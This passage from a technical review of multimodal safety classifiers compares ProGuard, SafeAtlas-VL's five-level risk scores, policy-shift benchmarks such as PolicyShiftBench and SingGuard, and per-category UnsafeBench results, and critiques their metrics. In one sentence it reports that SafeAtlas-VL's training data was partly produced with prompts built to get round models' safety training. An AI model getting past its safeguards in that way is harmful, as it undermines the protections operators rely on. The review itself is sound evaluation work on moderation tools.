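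(s − 0.7) / 0.6,

so a similarity of 0.85 earns 0.25 and a similarity of 0.7 earns nothing. A more lenient calculation uses the average similarity with a cut-off of 0.6, and the guard receives the larger of the two amounts. When the team showed experts pairs of proposed names, the experts preferred the higher-scoring name more than 80% of the time.

To test ProGuard, Yu and colleagues removed half the categories from each of seven taxonomy and dataset combinations. These are the averages across the seven, on scales of 0 to 100:

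| Model | F1 for detecting that no category fits | Score for the proposed name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 13.0 |
| ProGuard-3B | 49.4 | 20.9 |
| ProGuard-7B | 62.3 | 21.4 |

ProGuard does better than the two general models, which tend to force an unsafe item into one of the remaining categories, but it still does poorly in absolute terms. The advertised 64.8% improvement in describing unlisted risks is a rise in score from 13.0 to 21.4. Unlike the general models, ProGuard was trained on this scoring formula, though the synonyms for the outside taxonomies were new to it. Its F1 of 62.3 is also weaker than it looks, because a program that always answered "no category fits" would score about 67 if half the test items had lost their category.

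The test also uses only content already known to be unsafe. A guard must first classify a new kind of harm as unsafe, and deleting familiar categories from a list doesn't test whether it can.

Harms can be hard to categorize under an unfamiliar taxonomy, even when the model is given the list of categories. ProGuard-7B was given the relevant list in both tests, and it chose the right category for 76.0% of unsafe images under its own taxonomy but 29.9% under LlavaGuard's. The tests also used different images, so the taxonomy may not explain the whole drop.

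### Borderline items

Annotators also disagree about whether an item is unsafe at all. Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three human annotations per sample, and annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They offered a third label, "Needs Caution", for ambiguous content, which a service can block or allow depending on how strict its policy is.

Helff and colleagues had people grade images on four levels: highly unsafe, moderately unsafe, barely safe and generally safe. The larger LlavaGuard model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe images) of 93.9% on the two extreme levels and 87.8% on the two middle ones. Helff and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labelling keeps the score below 100% even for clear cases.

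When judges disagree, dataset builders often take a majority vote and discard items without a clear winner. This gives cleaner data but hides how close each vote was. A request that two judges call unsafe and one calls safe gets the same label as one that all three call unsafe. SafeAtlas-VL, published in August 2026, keeps track of how close the vote was and turns it into a grade.

### From three verdicts to five levels

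Vision-language models wrote four requests for each image and four responses to each request. Half of the requests and half of the responses came from prompts designed to get round the models' safety training, because the models would otherwise often have refused to write anything harmful. A different model checked each item for relevance. The final training set has 1,503,284 judgements on 746,895 images: 228,727 of images, 528,916 of requests and 745,641 of responses. Wang and colleagues have so far released a million of these judgements.

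Three guard models classified every request and response. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 each return one of two verdicts. Qwen3Guard, which reads only text, returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Together they can produce 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of verdicts.

Wang and colleagues found that the judges often classified the same item differently. The judges' test results support this finding. On one set of requests with images, GuardReasoner-VL has an F1 of 87.5 and Llama Guard 4 has 42.5.

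To rank the 12 combinations, the team ran the judges on validation data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL and calculated the share of items in each combination with an "unsafe" reference label. They then grouped combinations with similar shares. An item falls at either end of the scale only if all the judges agree.

| Level | Verdicts | Unsafe share of requests | Unsafe share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
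| 1. Safe core | All safe | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| 2. Safe leaning disputed | Mixed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| 3. Boundary uncertain | Mixed | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| 4. Unsafe leaning disputed | Mixed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| 5. Unsafe core | All unsafe | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The steady rise that Wang and colleagues cite in support of the ordering is weak evidence, because they used the same shares to form the groups. The figures for requests also need explaining, since the team's own survey of datasets describes all the requests in BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL as unsafe. The calibration must have used added or relabelled requests.

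For images, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each assigned a level and a category, and the team discarded any image on which the two models disagreed. Image and request labels therefore share a scale but differ in meaning. A level-3 image is one that both models rated borderline, while a level-3 request is one on which the judges split.

### From five levels to a score

The team fine-tuned vision-language models of three sizes to write the level and category as text. This training treats the five labels as five different phrases, so confusing level 1 with level 2 counts as no less wrong than confusing it with level 5. To use the order of the levels, the team then froze the model and added an ordinal head, a small network that predicts ranked classes.

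The head takes the model's internal vector for the last token of the input and reduces it to one number, r, which represents risk. It also learns four thresholds, β₁ < β₂ < β₃ < β₄, which are the same for every item. The probability that the item's level Z is above k is

P(Z > k) = 1 / (1 + exp(βₖ − r)), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4.

Suppose that r = 0 and the thresholds are −2.94, −1.39, 0.62 and 2.20. The four cumulative probabilities are then 0.95, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.10. Subtracting each from the one before it gives the probability of each level:

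- level 1: 1 − 0.95 = 0.05
- level 2: 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15
- level 3: 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45
- level 4: 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25
- level 5: 0.10

The predicted level is 3, the most probable one. The mean level is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.2, and the score is

100 × (3.2 − 1) / 4 = 55.

This equals the average of the four cumulative probabilities, multiplied by 100. If r rises to 2, the score rises to about 80.

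The training labels are also softened. For an item at level 3, the head's target is about 53% on that level rather than 100%, with 22% on each neighbouring level and 1.5% on each end level. This discourages overconfidence where adjacent levels are hard to tell apart.

Because the head scores each item with a single number r, two items with the same r always get the same five probabilities. The head therefore can't distinguish an item that is certainly middling from one that might be either harmless or very dangerous.

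An operator who needs a yes-or-no verdict still has to choose a threshold on the score. For two-class tests, Wang and colleagues tuned the threshold on validation data where they could. Their thresholds range from 20 to 65, so a score of 40 counts as unsafe on one dataset and safe on another.

### Checks against human judgement

Reviewers audited 4,500 images, requests and responses and judged 94.3% of them correct. The audit mainly checked whether the content was relevant and fitted its category. Two later studies tested the levels and scores themselves.

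In one study, five annotators rated each of 600 items on a five-level scale, and their most common answer served as the reference. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the reference exactly for 59.8% of items and came within one level for 91.7%. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model that always answered "level 3" would come within one level whenever the reference was 2, 3 or 4.

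The labels made from the judges' verdicts matched people less well than the model trained on them did, with 52.5% exact agreement and 83.8% within one level. Training on many examples probably averaged out some of the judges' individual mistakes. The model reached 71.5% exact agreement on the dataset's own test set, but the reference labels there come from the same automatic process as the training labels, so results on that set overstate how well the model matches people.

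In the other study, five annotators compared 600 pairs of items and said which item was riskier, or that the two were equal. In the table, concordance is the share of pairs in which annotators picked the higher-scoring item as riskier. The last column also counts ties as compatible with the scores.

| Difference in score | Concordance | Concordance, allowing ties |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 71.9% |
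| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 80.3% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 97.3% |

When two items' scores differed by less than 5 points, people called the higher-scoring item riskier in 34.4% of pairs, saw no difference in 37.5% and called the lower-scoring item riskier in 28.1%. A service that ranks items for review can rely on a difference of 30 points but should treat 52 and 55 as the same score.

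### Whether graded labels train better guards

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of their guard and averaged F1 over 11 tests of safe/unsafe classification. Each range covers the three model sizes.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Two classes | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five classes, written as text | 77.9–78.7 |
| Five classes, with a score from the probabilities of the written labels | 79.6–80.9 |
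| Ordinal head, exact labels | 79.8–80.9 |
| Ordinal head, softened labels | 80.4–81.2 |

Going from two classes to five adds about ten points, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the ordered labels. But the two-class version trained only on levels 1 and 5, so it had fewer examples than the others and no disputed ones, though the tests contain many hard cases. A fairer comparison would keep all the data and divide the middle levels between "safe" and "unsafe". Without that comparison, the ten points could come from the extra examples, their difficulty or the ordered labels.

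The gain from modelling the order explicitly is small and easier to isolate. The ordinal head with softened labels beats five written labels by two to three points and a score calculated from those labels by less than one point.

### Whether disagreement measures severity

The calibration measured the share of items at each level that break a rule. Wang and colleagues describe the score as a finer measure of risk severity, and the names of the levels also suggest a scale of harm. But the 55.8% share at level 3 means that slightly more than half of those requests were unsafe, not that each was moderately harmful.

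The number of judges that label a request unsafe doesn't always reflect how severe the harm is, and yes/no scores have the same problem. All three judges could easily label a request for help with stealing a chocolate bar unsafe, which would place it at level 5. A photograph of equipment for making a nerve agent, paired with the question "what is the next step?", would probably rank lower. Qwen3Guard never receives the image, so it would probably label the question safe. Even if both of the other judges labeled the request unsafe, it would land in one of the disputed levels, below the chocolate bar. This design tends to give cross-modal harm a lower grade because one judge sees only the text.

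Judges can also disagree because they apply different rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may differ in ability or in standards. They trained three small additional networks to predict each judge's verdicts, and with the largest model the predictions matched 80.8% to 90.2% of the time. If the disagreements were random, the verdicts would be much harder to predict. The result suggests that each judge has consistent standards or consistent blind spots, but it can't show which. If the judges have different standards, the average of the three is a compromise between policies that no particular service has adopted, and an operator might do better to follow the judge whose standard is closest to its own.

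The human comparisons are the best evidence that the score captures some severity, since people usually called the higher-scoring item riskier when the scores were far apart. But "riskier" can mean either more likely to break a rule or more harmful if it does, and the annotators gave a single answer. Asking them to rate the likelihood of a violation and the seriousness of the harm separately would show which one the score follows.

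## Classifying under rules that change

The correct label depends on the service's policy as well as the content. For example, a teaching site for medical students may show an anatomical photograph of a naked adult that a family app has to block. A policy shift is a change in the rules that changes the correct label of the same content. In the notation f(x, P), x stays fixed while P and the correct label y change.

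In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for many kinds of service. The table applies five of their nudity rules to two images that break no other part of the policies.

| Policy | Exposed genitals or female nipples | Anatomical photograph | Classical painting of a nude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and educational | Block unless medical | Pass | Block |
| Strict family | Always block | Block | Block |
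| General social media | Block unless artistic, cultural or sporting | Block | Pass |
| Lingerie shop | Always block | Block | Block |
| Creative community | Block unless artistic or medical | Pass | Pass |

An operator can't switch between these policies by moving the threshold on a single risk score, however well that score tracks severity. The painting would have to score higher than the photograph under the medical policy and lower under the social media policy.

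*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes large platforms with hundreds of policies that keep changing, and notes that a new policy starts with little labelled data. *Case as Judge* (2026) comes with a test set of 50,000 social media posts, and a policy change altered the correct labels of 10,000 of them.

Many newer guards therefore take the policy as input. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that accepts a custom policy in free text alongside the content. Older guards are harder to adapt to a custom policy. Llama Guard 4 uses its own taxonomy by default, so applying the rules of Bluesky, a social network, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) required overriding the normal call. Shieldstral took those rules without modification but needed ten calls per post, one for each harm label.

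Accepting a policy is no guarantee of following it, and the adaptability test in *Shieldstral* covered only text.

### SafeEditBench

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SafeEditBench to test guards under five policies, as described in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and had Nano Banana, Google's image editor, change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, so the general look of a scene is little help in classifying them. Human annotators then labelled the images under each policy.

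Google's Gemini generated the policies, which the supplement to the conference version, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), prints in full. They run from L1, the most permissive, to L5:

- L1 forbids little beyond threats, targeted harassment and fraud, and none of the test images breaks it.
- L2 has rules on hate groups, gore and self-harm but none on sexual content.
- L3 resembles the rules of an ordinary platform. Its ban on nudity exempts breastfeeding, post-mastectomy and medical images.
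- L4 imitates a state preoccupied with social harmony, and forbids health information that a "State Health Directorate" has not approved.
- L5 imitates a theocracy, and forbids any picture of a kiss.

The share of unsafe images rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5. Half of the images are edited versions, so some of those must also count as unsafe under L5.

Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, or reinforcement learning. The scores are accuracy for L1, which has no unsafe images, and F1 for the others.

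| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

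Supervised training on L1, where every label is "safe", produced a model that calls everything safe. Piao and colleagues also report severe drops on L1 and L2 after supervised training on L5, though their figures show a loss of about seven points on L1 and one on L2, with small gains on L3 and L4. Reinforcement learning hurt performance on other policies less, but it also improved performance on the training policy less. On L5 it added 2.5 points, compared with 14 for supervised training.

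Even the high scores on L5 are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 74 there, higher than the untrained model's. The test is also small. All the accuracies on L1 correspond to whole numbers of images out of 118, so one image changes accuracy by 0.85 points.

### SafeGuard-VL

Piao and colleagues suspected that training a model directly on labels ties it to one policy. Their guard model, SafeGuard-VL, first learns to describe unsafe content, then to judge it.

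Qwen2.5-VL tends to describe harmful images vaguely, leaving out the harmful part. It wrote captions for about 100,000 images, and Gemma 27B, a more permissive model, then added the missing details while keeping the rest of each caption. Fine-tuning on the revised captions teaches Qwen2.5-VL to mention details such as a wound or a weapon without judging whether the image is acceptable.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's training set. The model receives a reward when its label is correct under the policy supplied with the image.

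Piao and colleagues compared three versions of the same base model to see how classification training affects a model's other abilities. QwenGuard-7B learned LlavaGuard's answers by supervised fine-tuning. A version of SafeGuard-VL learned from the same data by reinforcement learning alone, without the captions. "General ability" is the average score on four benchmarks of ordinary questions about images.

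| Model | LlavaGuard's own test | SafeEditBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 57.08 | 48.68 | 56.92 |
| QwenGuard-7B, supervised | 84.57 | 32.76 | 35.98 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement only | 71.78 | 45.59 | 57.02 |

QwenGuard gained 27 points on the test that matches its training and lost 21 points in general ability. Much of the loss may come from a habit of giving safety assessments rather than from lost knowledge. When asked to count the oncoming cars in a photograph and reply with one letter, QwenGuard returned a safety assessment of the street. Its score on BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 54.66 to 12.05, which is lower than random guessing would score.

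A guard model that never interacts with users can be bad at counting cars, but it must still follow instructions because it receives the policy as an instruction. QwenGuard's score on SafeEditBench also fell by 16 points.

The results provide less evidence about whether SafeGuard-VL can follow new policies. The version trained only with reinforcement learning scored slightly lower on SafeEditBench than the starting model, which had no safety training. Training that version on edited image pairs raised its score to 49.43, less than a point above the starting model's. The published averages don't quite match the five separate policy scores, but recalculating them leaves a gap of only about one point. Nano Banana would not create explicit harmful content, so the edits only remove harm. A model trained on the pairs could therefore learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety.

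Piao and colleagues do not report a SafeEditBench score for the full two-stage guard. The guard did best on UnsafeBench, which they ran under one fixed policy. Its general-ability score was 53.09, about four points below the original model's.

### PolicyShiftBench

Annotators for PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues released in July 2026, record facts about each image rather than deciding whether it is acceptable. A program then uses those facts to work out the label under each policy.

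The benchmark has seven risk categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, intellectual property, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text within images. Three vision-language models answer 53 yes/no questions about each image, such as whether it shows exposed genitals, a licence plate or a medical context. The majority answer becomes an attribute of the image. Each policy is an explicit rule over these attributes. The medical policy's rule on exposure, for example, is

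block if (exposed genitals or female nipples) and not (medical or educational).

For the anatomical photograph, both attributes are true, so this rule passes it. The strict family rule has no exemption and blocks it.

Every test prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the image is unsafe if any of them blocks it. The benchmark has 2,000 such cases built from 265 images, an average of 7.55 per image, and 262 of the images are safe in some cases and unsafe in others. Half of the cases come from 16 policies that also appear in the training data, and half from 12 held-out policies. Each half contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

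This method makes labels easy to check, because any change in a label traces to a particular clause. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the attributes, although agreement is easier because most attributes are plainly absent from any given picture. If the models made the same mistake about an attribute, it would affect every policy that uses that attribute.

The executable rules can also differ from the written policy that a guard reads. The written social media policy allows medical and educational content, but its executable rule exempts only art, culture and sport from the ban on exposed genitals. The benchmark would therefore mark a guard wrong for allowing the anatomical photograph, even though the guard had followed the written policy. Reviewers who saw the answers judged 95% of the labels reasonable, so such problems seem uncommon but not negligible.

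#### The Policy Shift Score

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a guard changes its verdict when the rules change, so Song and colleagues define a Policy Shift Score (PSS). Let yᵢ be the correct label of case i and ŷᵢ the model's verdict. The calculation has four steps:

1. Group the cases that share an image x and a target category c.
2. Within each group, list every pair of cases (i, j) whose correct labels differ. Each is a flip pair.
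3. Give a flip pair φᵢⱼ = 1 if ŷᵢ = yᵢ and ŷⱼ = yⱼ, and 0 otherwise. The group's score s(x, c) is the average of φᵢⱼ over its flip pairs.
4. Average s(x, c) over all groups that have at least one flip pair. The result is the PSS.

Suppose two policies block an image and two permit it, which makes four flip pairs. A guard that is right about both blocking policies and one of the permitting policies is 75% accurate. It gets two of the four pairs right, so the group scores 0.5. Averaging by group stops images with many policies from dominating the result.

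A guard that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 on balanced data and a PSS of 0. A guard that guesses at random has a PSS of about 25, because it has a one-in-four chance of getting both halves of a pair right. A score well below 25 therefore means the guard tends to give an image the same verdict regardless of the policy.

#### Results

These are averages over the familiar and held-out policies, in per cent:

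| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

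GuardReasoner-VL-7B and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same F1, but GPT-5.4's PSS is more than four times as high. GuardReasoner-VL flags many images, and half of the cases are unsafe, so it is often correct by chance. Llama Guard 4 passes most images and almost never changes its verdict when the rules change, as expected of a guard built around its own taxonomy.

Larger models do better on PSS, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still does little better than chance. Reasoning also helped a general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, raising its PSS from 18.6 to 29.8, but the time per image rose from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. This supports the idea that reasoning helps more with unfamiliar rules than with standard ones.

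Song and colleagues do not report a PSS for people. If a person's mistakes on the two halves of a pair were independent, an accuracy of 89.0% would imply a PSS of about 79.

### Training on pairs of policies

PolicyShiftGuard is trained from Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. The first stage uses 3,000 cases that list the policies in random order with changing identifiers, so the model can't rely on where a rule usually appears. The model outputs "false" for a safe image and "true" with a category number for an unsafe one.

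The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. The two examples in each pair share an image and target category, but one has a policy that blocks the image (q⁺) and the other has a policy that permits it (q⁻). These pairs draw on additional policies, such as rules for a dating app or a museum archive, that appear in neither half of the benchmark.

Let s(q) be the model's score for the answer "true", meaning unsafe. The pair loss is

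L = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]),

where m is the margin by which the blocking policy should outscore the permitting one. Take m = 1, and suppose that the anatomical photograph scores 2.0 under the family policy and 1.7 under the medical policy. The gap is 0.3, so the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the scores apart. Once they reach 2.4 and 0.9, the gap is 1.5 and the loss is 0.

Raising both scores by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged, so the guard can reduce it only by scoring the photograph differently under the two policies. But the loss is also 0 if the scores are 5.0 and 3.5, and the guard might then flag the photograph under both policies. Other parts of the training objective therefore train the guard to reach the correct verdict under each policy and to name the right category.

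Song and colleagues conclude from their ablations that the matched pairs are essential. Without the pair loss, the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 drops from 76.9 to 59.2. The model had scored 72.9 after the first stage, so training on the extra cases one at a time made it worse.

On the PSS, however, the second stage moved performance around more than it raised it:

| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | PSS, familiar policies | PSS, held-out policies | Average |
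|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 83.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| After the second stage | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

The paired training improved performance on new policies but worsened it on old ones. Song and colleagues report that randomizing the policies in the first stage lowered the held-out PSS by 9.7 points, which puts ordinary fine-tuning at 67.2. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen model therefore comes from training on images labelled under varied policies, and the pair loss adds a few points.

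Unlike the general model above, PolicyShiftGuard did worse when trained to write out its reasoning, with an average F1 of 64.6 compared with 76.9 when trained to give short answers. The two versions also used different training methods in the second stage, but the short-answer version was already 8.9 points ahead after the first.

### Policies the guard has not seen

PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy falls from 86.3% on familiar policies to 69.9% on held-out ones, and its F1 falls from 86.8 to 67.0. The 3-billion-parameter version's F1 falls further, from 85.6 to 47.8. People scored 90% on the held-out policies and 88% on the familiar ones, and Gemini 3 Flash also did better on the held-out policies, so they are not simply harder.

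One rule accounts for much of the fall. Most privacy policies block images that show identity documents. A held-out policy for a bank's identity check instead blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card, so it blocks a holiday snapshot but allows a passport. PolicyShiftGuard-7B classified 15.3% of these cases correctly, compared with 90.6% under the familiar privacy policies. Gemini 3 Flash classified 92.0% correctly, so the rule is clear enough to follow, although GPT-5.4 scored 51.3%.

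Without those 150 cases, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy on held-out policies would be about 80%, slightly ahead of Gemini's 76%. It handles new combinations of familiar triggers and exemptions, but seems to have learned to equate privacy violations with identity documents.

The PSS probably doesn't capture this failure. The benchmark has only one held-out privacy policy, so an image can't produce a flip within that category. This may be why the guard's held-out PSS (70.4) is higher than its accuracy.

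On SafeEditBench, which uses policies and images from another team, PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7, 13 points above the Qwen model it came from and 16 above SafeGuard-VL's reinforcement-only version. Its training therefore carries over to some quite different policies, including those of an imaginary theocracy. All the policies in both benchmarks are in English, and Song and colleagues did not test video, audio or conversations.

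### Changing the rules at run time

*LLaVAShield* (2025), which describes a guard for long conversations with images, tested a simple policy shift by deleting the rules that a conversation broke, so the correct label became "safe". The test catches guards that keep enforcing a deleted rule, but a guard that labeled everything safe would get a perfect score.

*SingGuard* tests changes in both directions, with 2,000 cases in four equal groups. Each case comes with new rules, some of which are distractors that do not apply. Where the correct answer is "unsafe", exactly one new rule applies and none of the original rules supplied does. The headline result compares two models on the same changed rules. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, reaches an accuracy of 0.6465, and SingGuard reaches 0.7415 in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one.

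| Usual label | Correct label under the new rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.524 | 0.758 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.944 | 0.916 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.380 | 0.570 |
| All cases | | 0.6465 | 0.7415 |

SingGuard is much better at enforcing new prohibitions and slightly worse at respecting new permissions. Its verdicts still depend on whether the content is usually unsafe or usually harmless. When a new rule forbids the content, SingGuard catches 75.8% of usually unsafe content and 57.0% of usually harmless content. When no rule forbids it, SingGuard wrongly flags 27.8% of usually unsafe content and 8.4% of usually harmless content.

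The training is meant to weaken these habits. The SingGuard team widened rules, narrowed them or added exemptions, and recalculated the same content's labels after each edit. During reinforcement learning, they excluded the opening verdict from the update so that the later reasoning could more easily overturn it.

The slow mode takes 7.28 seconds per item. A fast mode, which gives a verdict without reasoning, takes 0.43 seconds and has an accuracy of 0.7195. The hybrid mode stops after the opening verdict if the model is confident enough and otherwise reasons. It reaches an accuracy of 0.7383 in 0.67 seconds, so reasoning about every item adds very little accuracy. A larger general model, Qwen3-32B-Thinking, scored 0.7085 without any of this training, about three points below SingGuard. SingGuard's developers also built the test, and they generated its rules in much the same way as those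 in the training data.

### Keeping the rules outside the model

Another way to handle policy changes is to separate describing content from judging it. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* uses a content model to turn a video, image or post into a written summary, and a text-only policy model to classify that summary. When the rules change, the operator retrains only the policy model, which takes less compute than retraining a system that processes video.

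*Case as Judge* goes further and requires no retraining when the policy changes. Its system, CaseLaw, keeps a library of past cases with their labels. To classify a new post, it retrieves similar cases, takes a vote of their labels, and compares the result with a threshold. Moderators apply a new policy by editing the library. The model that represents the posts, trained on 100,000 annotated examples, stays the same.

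Both designs depend on the description containing the details needed to apply future rules. If the summary of a street photograph leaves out the QR code on a poster, a policy model that reads only the summary can't enforce a new ban on QR codes. The operator would have to change the content model and summarize the material again.

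## What test scores show across harm categories and benchmarks

Developers of image guards usually report F1 on public test sets, and several use UnsafeBench. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) takes its eleven harm categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E, an early image generator: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam.

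The team turned the definitions into 158 search phrases, such as "gun violence", and used them to search two collections. The real images came from LAION-5B, a collection of images from web pages, and the AI-generated ones came from Lexica, a gallery where people share such pictures. Two researchers judged each image by hand and a third broke ties. After dropping 2,786 images that they couldn't classify, they had 4,048 unsafe images and 6,098 safe ones. The safe images came from the same searches as the unsafe ones, so many of them closely resemble unsafe images.

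The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When a guard's output differs from the label, the output may be wrong, or it may match the judgment of an annotator who was outvoted.

Qu and colleagues' 2024 results, now dated, cover five older classifiers, including Q16 and NudeNet, and three vision-language models. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, did best, with an overall F1 of 0.709. Across all the classifiers, average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking content and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and 0.71 when given the definitions and instructed to use them instead of its own.

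### Scores by category in 2026

Piao and colleagues tested newer guards on nine of the eleven categories, with OpenAI's content policy in the prompt. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for their own guard, SafeGuard-VL, the base model it was trained from, and two other guards.

| Category | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | QwenGuard-7B | ShieldGemma 2 | SafeGuard-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35.5 | 51.2 | 72.9 | 89.0 |
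| Shocking | 47.2 | 74.2 | 43.9 | 79.0 |
| Political | 23.3 | 12.2 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Violence | 69.1 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| Deception | 33.9 | 23.0 | 45.2 | 66.7 |
| Spam | 23.0 | 3.7 | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| Illegal activity | 37.5 | 25.2 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| Self-harm | 55.3 | 59.6 | 15.0 | 55.2 |
| Hate | 24.5 | 26.3 | 24.1 | 50.6 |
| Overall | 41.7 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 72.2 |

Training raised SafeGuard-VL's score on sexual content by more than 50 points but barely raised its scores on violence and self-harm. The training captions described explicit details, which may explain the large gain on sexual content. ShieldGemma 2's score of 24.1 on hate is a poor guide to its quality because Google trained it only on sexual, dangerous and violent content.

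The F1 scores in the table exaggerate how much worse guards are at detecting hateful images than sexual ones, because the categories contain very different proportions of unsafe images. Qu and colleagues report that GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones in the same category. Together with its F1 of 0.423, these rates imply that about 16% of the images in the hate category were unsafe. Q16's error rates imply nearly the same proportion. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a commercial moderation system for children, reports that 65% of the images in the sexual category were unsafe, or 683 of 1,054.

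With the error rates it had on hate, GPT-4V would have an F1 of 0.82 on a set that was 65% unsafe. It actually scored 0.847 on sexual content, so nearly all of the gap between its two scores could come from the different shares of unsafe images. The same caution applies to SafeGuard-VL's scores of 89.0 on sexual content and 50.6 on hate. If its test images had the same proportions, flagging every image would score about 79 on sexual content and about 27 on hate. SafeGuard-VL would then have beaten that baseline by more on hate, and ShieldGemma 2 would have fallen below it on both.

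### What a guard can see in the picture

Some harms are visible in the image itself. Exposed genitals, an open wound or a severed limb look much the same whoever posts the picture, so a guard mainly has to recognize them and apply the rule. Political images may be similar, since a campaign poster or a famous politician makes the topic clear.

Recognizing other harms requires background knowledge or knowing an image's purpose. A hate symbol is visible, but only someone who knows its history can tell that it is hateful. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V classified as safe, including tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic cartoon known as the Happy Merchant. For deception and spam, the image often doesn't show the fact that determines the correct label. A photograph of a bank letter could be a record of real correspondence or part of a fraud. Self-harm can be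 ambiguous in the same way, since a bandaged wrist might follow self-harm or surgery.

Omni-UBench gives better evidence that harm that depends on context is hard to classify, because it measures accuracy in each category on unsafe content only, so the proportion of unsafe items can't distort the results. In *Omni-UBench*, four of the best-performing models averaged about 0.90 on plainly harmful content such as illegal activity and fraud, 0.73 on unlicensed professional advice, and 0.55 on "other sensitive topics" such as ethics and politics. The low accuracy on sensitive topics is partly due to the labels. Reasonable policies differ on whether a model may argue for one side of a political question, and a guard that follows a more permissive policy than the benchmark's will score lower.

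Text inside images also causes problems for detectors, and *ShieldGemma 2* places it outside its detector's scope. In UnsafeBench's sexual category, Panchal and colleagues found 44 images whose safety depended mainly on embedded text, 25 of them unsafe. ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 of the 25 unsafe images but also flagged 14 of the 19 safe ones. LlavaGuard caught 14 of the unsafe images. The team's own system, which extracts the text and passes it to a language model, caught all 25.

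These figures come from the system's developers, and the sample is tiny. The larger results are also inconsistent. ShieldGemma 2's 93.56% recall on all 1,054 images means it missed about 44 unsafe ones, but its 40% recall on the subset of 257 images with embedded text means it missed 93. A subset can't contain more misses than the whole set, so the labels or settings must have differed between the two tests.

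### Video

Guards are far worse at detecting harm in video alone than in other media. *Omni-UBench* reports an average recall of 0.86 for text, 0.90 for audio and 0.89 for images, but 0.42 for video without accompanying text or sound.

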